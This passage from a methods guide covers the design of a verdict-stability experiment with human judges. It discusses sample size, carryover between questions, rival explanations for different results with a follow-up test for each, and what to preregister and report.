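With six questions per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so the researcher needs 405 verdicts per arm from 68 judges. With a correlation of 0.3, she needs 675 verdicts from 113 judges. The analysis has to group each judge's verdicts together, for example with clustered standard errors, or the confidence intervals will be too narrow. Six hours of reading is a lot to ask of a judge, so the packs would have to be shorter.

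Adding more judges does not make up for having few questions. If the pull is 24 points on some questions and zero on others, testing more judges on the same six questions will not show what would happen on a seventh. It is better to give different judges different questions from a larger set and determine the leading side separately for each question.

Each judge should stay in the same arm throughout. Someone who has just given a verdict on the congestion charge will expect to give one on the next question, and may privately decide even if nobody asks. Suppose recording a verdict has a 12-point effect on the first question, but judges then switch arms and this expectation halves the measured effect to six points on the second. Averaging the two gives nine points, which is too low.

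Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that such an average is correct only if the carryover from the first question to the second is equal, on average, for both orders. Researchers often test for unequal carryover and combine the two rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, this test is less likely to detect a carryover difference than the first round alone is to detect an equally large treatment effect. When they artificially added a difference of 0.2 points to one order in a real survey with a three-point scale, the test did not detect it. They still favor asking the same person under both conditions, which halved the standard error in that survey, but they recommend explaining why carryover should be equal and reporting how large a difference would overturn the result. It is hard to argue that carryover would be equal for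 recorded verdicts.

### Patterns and their explanations

Other results from the same arms would call for different follow-up tests.

| Result | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is much lower after two weeks than on the same day | Views changed, or same-day judges repeated answers from memory | Ask same-day judges to recall their first verdict, and add a third wave for the others |
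| Arm 1 is more stable than arm 4 | The debate gave judges better reasons, or was easier to remember | Ask a related question that a remembered verdict does not answer |
| Arm 1 is less stable than arm 4 | The debate's influence wore off, or it made the question look closer | Let a random half of arm 1 reread the debate |
| Arm 2 is less stable than arm 1 | The debate left out something important, or the pack was slanted | Repeat with a pack that another team chose |
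| Arms 1 and 2 are equally stable | The debate covered what mattered, judges skimmed the pack, or they held on to their verdicts | Test what judges learned, and compare arms 2 and 3 with a one-sided pack |
| Arm 2 favors the first-day leader more than arm 3 does | The recorded verdict pulled, or deciding made judges remember the debate better | Test memory of the arguments, and add the fifth arm |
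| Arms 2 and 3 end the same | A recorded verdict has little pull, arm 3 decided privately, or effects on the two sides canceled out | Use a one-sided pack and more judges |
| Changes last longer in arm 2 than in arm 1 | Reading changed views, or different kinds of people changed | Compare lasting changes across whole arms, then give judges a new counterargument |

### What to fix in advance and report

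The researcher should write down and register these decisions before recruiting anyone:

- the wording of the question, the interval between waves and the contents of the pack, including who chose them
- the main comparisons, the significance level and the smallest difference worth detecting
- how she will determine the leading side
- the rules for excluding judges. Liu and colleagues removed 31 of 400 people who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. If the arms lose different kinds of people to such rules, they are no longer comparable, so she should also report the results with everyone included.

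The report should then include:

- how many judges she assigned to each arm, how many left and why, and how many she analyzed, as in the flow diagram from CONSORT (2025), a reporting guideline for randomized trials
- a table of first and later verdicts for arms 1, 2 and 4 and the same-day group, and the final verdicts for arm 3
- every planned comparison with its interval, including those that found nothing
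- the transcript, the pack, the anonymous data and any departures from the plan
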